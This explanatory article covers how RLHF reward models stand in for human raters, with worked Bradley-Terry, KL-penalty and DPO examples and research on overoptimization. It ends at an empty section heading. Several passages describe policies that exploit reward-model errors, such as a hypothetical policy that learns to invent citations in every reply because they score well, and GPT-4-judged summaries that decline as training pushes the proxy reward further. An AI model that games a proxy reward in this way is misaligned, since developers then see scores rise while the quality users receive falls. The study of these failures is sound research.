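# Reward models as substitutes for human feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback

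## How a reward model takes the raters' place in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare a limited number of the model's replies and pick the better ones. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. During training it scores replies that no person ever reads, so the method depends on its scores standing in for the raters' judgements. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one part of "post-training", the longer process that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

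### Why training needs so many scores

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives each situation a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole reply, so the model itself is the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible reply, and sampling draws one of them.

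The training loop draws a prompt, samples a reply, obtains a score for it and adjusts the policy's weights. Lambert writes the adjustment as the direction in which the weights must move to make the reply more probable, multiplied by a number for how good the reply was. A positive number makes the reply more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Without a number, there is no update. Each update changes the policy, so the next batch contains new replies that need scores.

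People cannot rate replies as fast as training produces them. An Anthropic experiment from 2022 that Lambert describes reached 150,000 sampled replies, which is not a large number for a run. At one minute per reply, rating them all would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) sampled 2 million replies in a run, which would take about 33,000 hours to rate at the same pace. Training would also have to wait for the ratings. Their summarisation runs processed replies in batches of 512, so a single rater would have needed eight and a half hours for each of about 3,900 batches.

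*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had posed the problem two years earlier, for simulated robots and Atari games. It called using a human directly as the reward function "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead learned a reward function from human judgements and used reinforcement learning to optimise it. People then had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the paper estimated that the method reduced the feedback needed by roughly three orders of magnitude. Human time then cost about as much as computing. For an Atari game, 5,000 labels took about five hours, worth some $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25.

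Training on language tasks also used far fewer human judgements than scored replies, though the gap was smaller than for Atari. Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 judgements for tasks about writing style, or one for every 400 replies the reward model scored, and 60,000 for summarisation, or one for every 33. Human judgements of long, difficult text cost more than the Atari labels did. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000.

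### The pipeline, and where people are in it

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the arrangement that became standard, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

In the first stage of training, which is supervised, GPT-3 learned to imitate examples of good replies written by about 40 contractors. The resulting policy could answer questions passably, which made its replies worth comparing.

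Next, raters (the people who judge outputs to produce training labels) ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A comparison is one judgement that one of two outputs for the same prompt is better, so a ranking of four replies contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. Raters could have scored each reply instead, but Christiano and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues both found that people compare more consistently than they assign absolute numbers. However, a comparison is only relative. As Lambert points out, the preferred reply may be wrong, as long as the alternative was worse.

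In the third stage, engineers fit the reward model. They take a language model and replace the output layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that produces a single number for a prompt and reply. They then adjust the weights until the replies that raters preferred tend to receive the higher numbers.

In the last stage, the policy learns from the reward model's scores. InstructGPT's policy answered a new set of prompts written by customers, and the reward model scored each answer without any human rating it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then used the scores to update the policy, limiting how much it changed at each step.

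| Stage | What people do | Amount in InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | Write example replies | about 13,000 prompts |
| Comparisons | Rank the model's replies | 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 replies each |
| Reward model fitting | Nothing | the same rankings |
| Policy training | Nothing, beyond having written the prompts | 31,000 prompts, no labels |

Human raters evaluate the finished model, and they may also return earlier to supply comparisons for updating the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model fixed while the policy trained. They noted that one can then collect comparisons on the improved policy, fit a new reward model and repeat the process, though most of their own comparisons came from the supervised models. Ziegler and colleagues tried both a frozen reward model and one that they refitted 19 times during a run. Christiano and colleagues collected labels,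 fitted the reward model and trained the policy at the same time, and found that gathering labels only at the start could lead to bizarre behaviour. Under all of these schedules, raters' judgements affect the policy only through the reward model.

Lambert describes leading models of 2026 that go through many more rounds of training than earlier models did. Some of these rounds use problems whose answers a program can check, so they don't need a model of human preference.

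### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices and the training loop needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every reply has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

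The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that raters will prefer either one is 50%. The predicted chance that they will prefer the higher-scoring reply rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other.

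Fitting runs the formula backwards, from observed choices to scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the replies of many models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that reply. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa reply 1.4 and the Zuma reply 0.4. The gap is 1, so the model assigned a probability of 73% to the choice the rater made. The loss, the quantity that fitting tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

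loss = −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

The loss here is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the model would have given the rater's choice a probability of only 27%, and the loss would be 1.31. If the chosen reply had scored 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss would be 0.13. Each step of fitting pushes the chosen reply's score up and the rejected one's down, most strongly where the prediction was most wrong.

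Nothing in the loss is specific to South Africa. The Ramaphosa reply was correct, but it was also longer and more careful, and a preference for any of these qualities would explain this one comparison equally well. Separating correctness from length, for example, requires other comparisons in which the correct reply is not the longer one.

The gap between two replies' scores reflects how reliably raters choose one over the other, which need not match how much better it is. If nearly everyone picks the version without a typo, the formula requires a large gap, even if the improvement is trivial. The predicted preference approaches 100% as the gap grows, but raters sometimes make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the prediction at 95%.

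Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes neither the prediction nor the loss. Scores of 101.4 and 100.4, for example, have the same gap as 1.4 and 0.4. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since raters compare only replies to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues note that pairwise data can identify differences in reward but not its level. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than tax advice that scores 1. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the contractors' own example replies had an average score of 0.

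Adding a constant to every score does not change the best policy either, because it raises the expected reward of every policy by the same amount. Doubling the scores, however, turns a predicted preference of 73% into one of 88% and gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty used in policy training.

### What the policy is trained to maximise

If the policy simply maximised the reward model's score, it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting point. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives reply y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability under a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The policy should maximise

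expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where the KL divergence is the average, over replies sampled from the current policy, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the current policy favours replies that the starting policy would seldom have produced.

The training program subtracts β times the log-ratio from each reply's score. A reply that has become 20 times more probable since training began has a log-ratio of 3. With β at 0.02, the value in InstructGPT, the penalty is 0.06. With β at 0.5, it is 1.5, enough to cancel a score advantage that corresponds to a 73% preference.

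Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's replies varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, they asked raters only about style and also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. The new policy is the old one with each reply's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and then normalized by Z(x). Lambert derives this by dividing the objective by β and writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β). Combining the logarithms leaves log Z(x) minus the KL divergence between π and π*. Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence can't be negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero,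 which happens when π equals π*.

Suppose the starting policy gives reply A with probability 90% and reply B with probability 10%, and the reward model scores B one point higher.

| β | Probability of reply B at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

β sets how much reward the policy must gain to offset a given departure from the starting policy. When β is large, the policy barely changes, whatever the scores. As β shrinks, even small differences in score come to determine which replies the policy produces, but a reply that had zero probability under the starting policy still has zero probability.

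The same formula shows roughly how much an error in the reward model matters. If the reward model overrates a reply by one point, the optimal policy multiplies that reply's weight by an extra 2.7 when β is 1, and by an extra 22,000 when β is 0.1. Points a reply gets by error raise its weight as much as points it deserves. A training run of limited length may stop well short of this optimum, which reduces the effect. But Lambert reports that many projects training models to reason have removed the KL penalty. This sets β to zero, and the optimal policy then gives only the highest-scoring reply.

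### Proxy and true reward, on-policy and off-policy

A proxy reward is the score that the policy is trained to raise, which in RLHF is the reward model's output. The true reward is the score that would express what the raters' judgement is meant to capture. Nobody observes the true reward, but researchers assume it exists so that they can ask whether the proxy went wrong.

The raters' choices are also only a proxy for the true reward. When Ouyang and colleagues collected training data for InstructGPT, they told raters to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about. Even a reward model that predicted every training comparison perfectly would therefore have been a proxy, fitted to different priorities. A proxy can differ from the true reward for at least two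 reasons: the reward model can mispredict the raters' choices, and those choices can differ from what the developers wanted.

Outputs are on-policy if they are sampled from the policy currently being trained, and off-policy if they come from anywhere else, including an earlier version of the same model. Lambert notes a looser usage in discussions of preference data, where "on-policy" covers comparisons of replies from the current family of models. The strict sense is more useful here because it shows a mismatch between the comparisons used to train the reward model and the replies it scores during policy training. Those replies are on-policy, but the comparisons are off-policy as soon as the first update changes the policy, and become more so with every later update.

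Ziegler and colleagues warned that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's replies has to score replies from a policy that may have become very different. The KL penalty slows the policy's move away from the replies people have compared, and fresh comparisons let researchers update the reward model as the policy changes.

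## The case for substitution, premise by premise

A reward model can replace raters in two senses. Under a prediction standard, given two replies to a prompt, it must assign the higher score to the one a rater would pick. Under a training standard, a policy trained on its scores must produce replies that raters like as much as those of a policy trained on the raters' own scores for each reply. Developers fit reward models to predict raters' choices, but use them to train policies.

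A reward model can meet the prediction standard but fail the training standard. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the starting policy's replies contains an invented citation. Raters reject these replies, but the reward model scores them above all others, perhaps because citations usually accompany careful answers. It ranks all remaining pairs as the raters would. About 2% of random pairs include an invented citation, so the reward model agrees with the raters on about 98% of comparisons. Yet a policy trained hard on its scores will learn to invent a citation in every reply, whereas training on the raters' own scores would have removed the habit.

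During training, developers can't observe whether this is happening. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a critical analysis of the method, distinguishes a policy's average true reward from its average score under the reward model. RLHF is meant to raise the true reward, but in practice developers can verify only that the score went up. A higher score may be weak evidence of a higher true reward if the reward model is inaccurate on the replies it is scoring, as in the example, where every invented citation raises the score.

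The argument that a reward model can nevertheless meet the training standard rests on four premises:

1. Raters' choices express one stable score.
2. Comparisons are enough to recover that score.
3. Judging replies is easier to learn than producing them, so a reward model needs fewer labels than a policy would.
4. The recovered score stays accurate for the replies that training will produce.

### Raters' choices express one stable score

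Raters often disagree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that had not taken the test and supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier project on summarisation, even the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

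Disagreement doesn't by itself refute the premise, because under the Bradley-Terry model raters should split when two replies have similar scores. But it limits how well anything can predict an individual rater's choice. If every comparison were equally hard and raters chose independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each rater picks the more popular reply about 84% of the time. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same agreement rate would mean that they were unanimous on 45% of pairs, and the more popular reply would match an individual's choice only 73% of the time. Someone who knew which reply was more popular in every pair would therefore predict a single rater's choice between 73% and 84% of the time.

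InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training data with 72.4% accuracy. When Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters into five groups and tested each reward model on the group left out of its training data, accuracy was 69.6%. That second figure could be close to the best possible accuracy or well below it, depending on how the raters' disagreement was distributed.

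Random mistakes average out as comparisons accumulate, but differences in what people want do not. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a blunt explanation of a diagnosis and 40% prefer a gentle one. The fitted scores differ by 0.41. If the starting policy gives each version half the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the blunt one 98% of the time, even though only 60% of raters prefer it.

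Chaudhari and colleagues object that a single score averages over everyone who gave feedback, so it may not match any one person's preferences. Using a single score also assumes that a person would always rate the same reply the same way. They suggest treating the reward as a distribution, which would reflect differences between people and changes in one person's judgement. A distribution would preserve the 60–40 split, but developers would still have to decide how the policy should handle it. For example, they could adapt replies to each user or avoid replies that a minority strongly dislikes.

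Developers can also reduce disagreement by training raters to apply the same criteria. Ouyang and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Less disagreement makes a single score more realistic, but the score then reflects the instructions as well as the raters' own preferences.

Some preferences don't fit any single score, however carefully developers average them. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, the usual models force preferences to be transitive: if raters prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. Actual preferences can form cycles. This can happen in a population even if nobody in it has cyclic preferences, as Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show with three equally large groups of people and three replies:

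| Group | Prefers | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First third | B to A | No preference |
| Second third | A to C | No preference |
| Last third | C to B | No preference |

Across the whole population, B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each two-thirds of the time. To match these figures, the Bradley-Terry model would have to score B 0.69 above A, A 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above B, which is impossible. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% split for every pair.

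A small change in the groups' sizes then has a large effect. If the group that prefers B to A is slightly smaller than the others, reply A gets the highest score, and a policy that only maximises the score always gives A. If that group is slightly larger, the policy always gives B.

Munos and colleagues replace the score with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a person would prefer one reply to another. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy whose replies people prefer at least half the time to those of any rival policy. If the group that prefers B to A makes up 30% of the population and the other two groups 35% each, the equilibrium policy gives A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%. Small changes in the population now produce only small changes in the policy.

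To train such a policy, they sample one reply from it and another from an opponent, such as a blend of the current and starting policies. The reward is the probability that the first reply wins. They tested the method on summarisation. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) later developed a more stable version, proved that it converges and applied it to post-training language models. This approach still replaces raters with a learned model, but that model compares replies instead of giving each one a single score.

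Munos and colleagues identify another difficulty with fitting a single score, which is that a reply's score depends on the replies it was compared with. In the three-group example, A gets a high score if the dataset is mostly C and a low score if it is mostly B. Even with unlimited comparisons, the score depends on the policy that generated the replies. A reward model could therefore fit the starting policy's replies as well as possible and still be wrong for a later policy, even if what people want hasn't changed.

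### Comparisons are enough to recover that score

Even if a single score exists, raters reveal it only through their choices. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that this need not make learning much harder if the true reward belongs to a known family of functions and the link function is known. The link function turns a gap between scores into a probability of being preferred, and in the Bradley-Terry model it is the logistic function.

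Their method keeps a set of candidate reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. To score an output during training, it checks how far each candidate places that output above or below a fixed reference. If the candidates roughly agree, the method returns a score without asking anyone. If they disagree, people compare the output with the reference several times, and the method discards the candidates that no longer fit. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the family of reward functions is and how accurate the scores must be. It does not grow with the number of outputs scored, which makes RLHF affordable.

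Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a procedure closer to the one used for InstructGPT. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features of the prompt and reply, such as the values in a language model's last layer before its output. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons. Splitting rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, also works, though fitting whole rankings uses large datasets more efficiently. The features of actual reward models are not fixed, because fitting changes them as well as the weights.

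These results need the right link function. In an example adapted from Wang and colleagues, there are three possible outcomes. Raters prefer the best to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle to the worst 80% of the time, and the best to the worst 90.3% of the time. Two sets of scores fit these figures:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic link function | 0.85 | 0 | −1.39 |
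| A different link function | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |

Suppose the policy can either produce the middle outcome every time or take a gamble that produces the best outcome 61% of the time and the worst 39% of the time. The gamble averages about −0.02 under the logistic scores, which makes the middle outcome preferable, but 0.005 under the other scores, which makes the gamble preferable. Even if we knew every preference probability exactly, we could not tell from them which choice is right.

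If raters always prefer the best outcome to the middle one and the middle one to the worst, their comparisons reveal the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. Scores of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these choices, but so do 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes averages −0.25 under the first set of scores, which is worse than the middle outcome, and 0.25 under the second, which is better. Some inconsistency among raters is useful because the size of a gap has to be inferred from how often they disagree.

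For the same reason, large gaps are hard to measure. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will prefer the better reply 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6. Telling the two gaps apart would take on the order of a thousand comparisons.

If a policy could freely choose one reply for each prompt, the order of the replies would be enough, because the best reply is the same on any scale that preserves the order. The distances between rewards matter when the policy faces a trade-off. The KL penalty creates one, since a better reply may require a larger departure from the starting policy. Another arises when an outcome depends on something the policy doesn't control, such as a user's next message.

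### Judging is easier to learn than producing

Developers could skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for instance, adjusts the policy to make preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, the usual reason for training a reward model is that developers expect its errors on new cases to fall faster than a policy's as they collect more labels.

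Reward models often have the same architecture as the policy, start from the same weights and learn from the same comparisons. Their scores on new replies add no information about the raters beyond what those comparisons contained. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under idealised conditions, training a policy through a reward model leads to the same policy as training it directly on the comparisons. The reward model and the policy must be able to represent the same set of reward functions, and training must find the exact optimum in both cases.

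In their experiments, however, the reward model helped. The task was to summarise online posts, using an existing dataset of human comparisons. In the direct method, they trained a policy on the comparisons with DPO. In the other, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons and used it to score 25 summaries per prompt, sampled from the policy. They then paired the highest-scoring summary for each prompt with the lowest-scoring one and trained on those pairs with DPO. Both methods started from the same model and used the same settings.

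GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred summaries from policies trained with a reward model over those from policies trained directly on the preference comparisons. The difference in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of preference data. The reward model even improved a policy that had already been trained directly on the same comparisons.

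They attribute this to a gap between producing a good output (generation) and recognising one (verification). In a maze, for example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy that produces one must choose the right direction at every junction. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, a limited set of comparisons may be enough to train a reward model that judges routes but not a policy that produces them. Reinforcement learning can then search for a policy that the reward model scores highly.

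Several results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary from a batch almost as well as one the same size as the policy. Separate reward models also predicted unseen comparisons better than policies used as judges. Nearly tripling the number of prompts the policy summarized barely improved the result, which counts against the idea that the benefit comes from extra policy samples.

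Swamy and colleagues then tested cases in which judging a summary should be no easier than writing one. When they asked for two-word summaries, the reward model improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. In another experiment, they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary matches the wording of a reference written by a person. To judge by that measure, a reward model would need the reference, and a policy that had it could reproduce it. The reward model brought no improvement in this experiment.

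If this explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear once there are enough comparisons to determine the right policy in every situation. The premise therefore fails when outputs are very short, when recognising a good answer requires already knowing it, or when labels are abundant. It should likewise be weak for obscure factual questions, where nothing in a reply reveals whether it is true. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to be larger for tasks that require longer planning, such as conversations with several turns, but did not test this.

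Their evidence comes mainly from summarisation, and they describe their explanation as the one they found the least evidence against. The claim it supports is also comparative, so a reward model may generalise better than a directly fitted policy and still make errors that a policy can exploit.

### The score stays accurate for the replies that training will produce

Chaudhari and colleagues use two ratios to express how little the comparisons cover. Context coverage is the number of prompts that received human feedback divided by the number of possible prompts. Output coverage is the number of outputs that received feedback divided by the number of possible outputs for those prompts.

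Human raters judge only a tiny fraction of the replies a model can produce. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the pieces of words it builds text from) can produce about 10^45 different ten-token outputs, while InstructGPT's raters ranked at most nine replies per prompt. Many reward functions fit such rankings perfectly but disagree about other replies, so zero error on the ranked replies does not guarantee accuracy on the rest.

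The ratios exaggerate the problem, however, because most of those outputs are gibberish that no policy would produce. A reward model can also score an unfamiliar reply correctly if it resembles ones that people compared. Zhu and colleagues use a more relevant notion of coverage, which depends on whether the compared replies differed in the features that make the best policy good. If raters never compared replies that differed in humour, their comparisons would not show how much they value it.

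Zhu and colleagues also show that a well-fitted reward model can produce a bad policy. They construct a problem with four actions in which the usual fitting procedure converges as comparisons accumulate. Yet a policy that always takes the action with the highest fitted score falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Their convergence result measures error only in the directions that the comparisons covered, so an action that raters seldom compared can keep a badly wrong score.

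For example, suppose raters have compared a good standard reply once with each of 20 unusual replies, all of which are really 2 points worse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater picks the worse reply 12% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the 20 wins its only comparison is 92%. Fitting the reward model then gives that reply a higher score than the standard one, and a policy trained to maximize the score will favor it over the standard one. A million more comparisons among common replies would not correct the mistake.

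Average error can hide the same problem. In the example, replies with invented citations made up 1% of the data. If the reward model's average error over all replies is 0.05 points, its average error on those replies could be as large as 5 points if it makes no errors on the others.

By the same arithmetic, low average error is enough when no kind of reply is too rare in the data. Suppose every kind makes up at least 1% of the data and the average error is 0.001. No kind can then be wrong by more than 0.1 points on average, so choosing the kind with the highest score loses at most 0.2 points of true reward. If the rarest kind makes up only one in a billion replies, the average error must be 10^−10 for the same guarantee. A sufficiently accurate reward model does lead to a good policy, but the rarer the replies that training can reach, the more accurate the model must be.

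The KL penalty makes rare replies harder to reach. Suppose that the reward model scores replies with invented citations 1 point above all others, which it scores equally. The optimal policy, starting from 1%, would produce them this often:

| β | Replies with invented citations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | over 99% |

A strong penalty keeps the error almost harmless, but it also limits what the policy can gain from scores that are correct.

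Zhu and colleagues recommend pessimism, which means scoring a policy at the low end of its plausible values given the comparisons. A rarely compared reply then no longer benefits from a lucky overestimate. In their four-action problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They see the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a practical form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near replies that the data cover. But pessimism cannot make up for missing data, and their guarantee weakens when the comparisons poorly cover the features of the best policy's replies.

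Another response is to collect comparisons where the reward model is uncertain, as Wang and colleagues' method does. They warn that fitting a complete reward function before training begins can be as hard as reinforcement learning itself, because someone must first find the outputs worth comparing, unless good data already exist. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start, their agent in the video game *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. This led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

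### Evidence that substitution has worked

The most direct test of the training standard would compare a policy trained on a reward model's scores with one trained on human scores for every reply. Human ratings are too expensive for that, but Christiano and colleagues came close by using simulated tasks with a known real reward, which they hid from the agent and used to measure the results.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared three sources of reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. One agent learned from the task's real reward. Others learned from reward models fitted to 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic comparisons, in which a program always chose the clip with the higher real reward. Another learned from a reward model fitted to 700 human comparisons. The difference in performance between the agents trained on the real reward and those trained on synthetic comparisons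 shows how much performance is lost by using comparisons and a reward model. The difference between the agents trained on synthetic and human comparisons shows how much human judgement departs from the real reward.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the real reward in all eight tasks, though the results were less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, it did slightly better than the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave more useful guidance because it rewarded behaviour that usually led to success later. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human comparisons did better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips of the robot standing upright.

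Seven Atari games were harder. Here the human version used 5,500 comparisons:

| Game | Result compared with training on the real reward |
|---|---|
| *BeamRider*, *Pong* | Synthetic comparisons matched it or came close, even with 3,300 labels |
| *Seaquest*, *Qbert* | Synthetic comparisons eventually came near it, but learning was slower |
| *Space Invaders*, *Breakout* | Synthetic comparisons never matched it, though the agent improved substantially |
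| *Enduro* | Human comparisons did better |

On most games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. In *Qbert*, the agent trained on human comparisons never passed the first level, perhaps because the one- to two-second clips were confusing to judge. In *Enduro*, a racing game, an agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so the real reward gave it little to learn from. People, however, rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

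Each human result comes from a single run, whereas the other results are averages of three or five runs. For two of the robotics tasks, one of the researchers supplied the comparisons because time was short. Even so, the experiments show that a reward model can train an agent nearly as well as the real reward when people keep supplying comparisons throughout training. They also show that a reward model that predicts the official reward less accurately can train the agent better, as happened in *Enduro* and on the Ant task, where the judgements departed from that reward.

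For language models, no real reward is available, so researchers ask people to compare the finished policies. Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, though both had 175 billion parameters. When GPT-3 received a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions, raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3's.

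However, these figures combine the effects of supervised training and the reward model, because GPT-3 had not learned from people's example replies. A better test of the reward model compares InstructGPT with the version that had completed only the supervised stage, and raters preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. Raters who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so InstructGPT had not merely learned the preferences of the people whose choices trained its reward model.

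Those results show that training on the reward model's scores improved the policy, as judged by raters. That isn't enough to meet the training standard, because the policy might have been better still if raters had scored every reply themselves.

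## Training without a reward model, with AI judges, or on users' reactions

Developers who don't want to rely on a reward model can train the policy directly on comparisons, have another language model judge its replies, or use its users' reactions. Each option removes part of the standard pipeline but may still leave a proxy reward with errors that the policy can exploit.

### Training straight from comparisons

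Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive their method (DPO) from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. That formula multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x), so taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting this difference into the loss for fitting a reward model produces a loss that depends only on the policy:

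loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

Here σ is the logistic function. Before training, the policy is identical to its starting copy, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance that raters prefer the chosen reply is 50%. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen reply 20 times more probable and the rejected one 20 times less probable. The logarithms are then about 3 and −3, their difference multiplied by β is 0.6, and the predicted chance rises to 65%. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.44.

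DPO needs no separate reward model and doesn't sample from the language model during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering single prompts.

In DPO, the policy itself serves as the proxy for human feedback, with β log(π/π_ref) as its implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this implicit reward can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, apart from a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore fits the same kind of score to the same comparisons as a separate reward model would. If raters in the dataset tended to pick longer replies, the policy can learn to write longer ones even without a separate reward model.

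DPO also lacks independent scores for fresh samples. A reward model can score a reply that the policy has just written, and a low score can show that a new habit is bad, whereas DPO trains only on replies already in the dataset. DPO's implicit reward also scores new replies, but the policy is already optimal for that reward, so training on those scores would not improve it. This may be part of why Swamy and colleagues got better summaries when a separate reward model scored fresh samples.

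### Overoptimization without a reward model

Overoptimization is training past the point where increasing the proxy reward also increases the true reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether it also occurs without a separate reward model. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three methods calculate their loss from the gap between the same two log-ratios, but they use different formulas. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap, whereas DPO's keeps falling as the gap grows.

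They used seven values of β for each method and model size. A smaller β gives the policy a larger KL budget, so it can move further from its starting point. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset, and they used each policy's win rate as a proxy for the true reward.

With all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. Policies with large budgets typically did best after seeing only 25% of the data, then got worse with further training. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest showed little or none when trained with IPO. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem, so the policies were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

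Developers could not have spotted the decline from the usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate. The win rate is also only a proxy for what people think of the summaries, because it is based on GPT-4's judgments.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with anything. A policy that gives A and B half the time each minimises the DPO loss. So does one that gives C almost every time, as long as it has reduced the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, because the loss contains no term for C. In ordinary RLHF, the KL penalty would increase if the policy moved to C, because training calculates the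 penalty on replies the policy samples.

In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. DPO can make an unfamiliar reply more likely without that reply ever being scored. A reward model can also overrate an unfamiliar reply, but the policy has to produce the reply before training can reinforce it.

### Asking people which version of the policy is better
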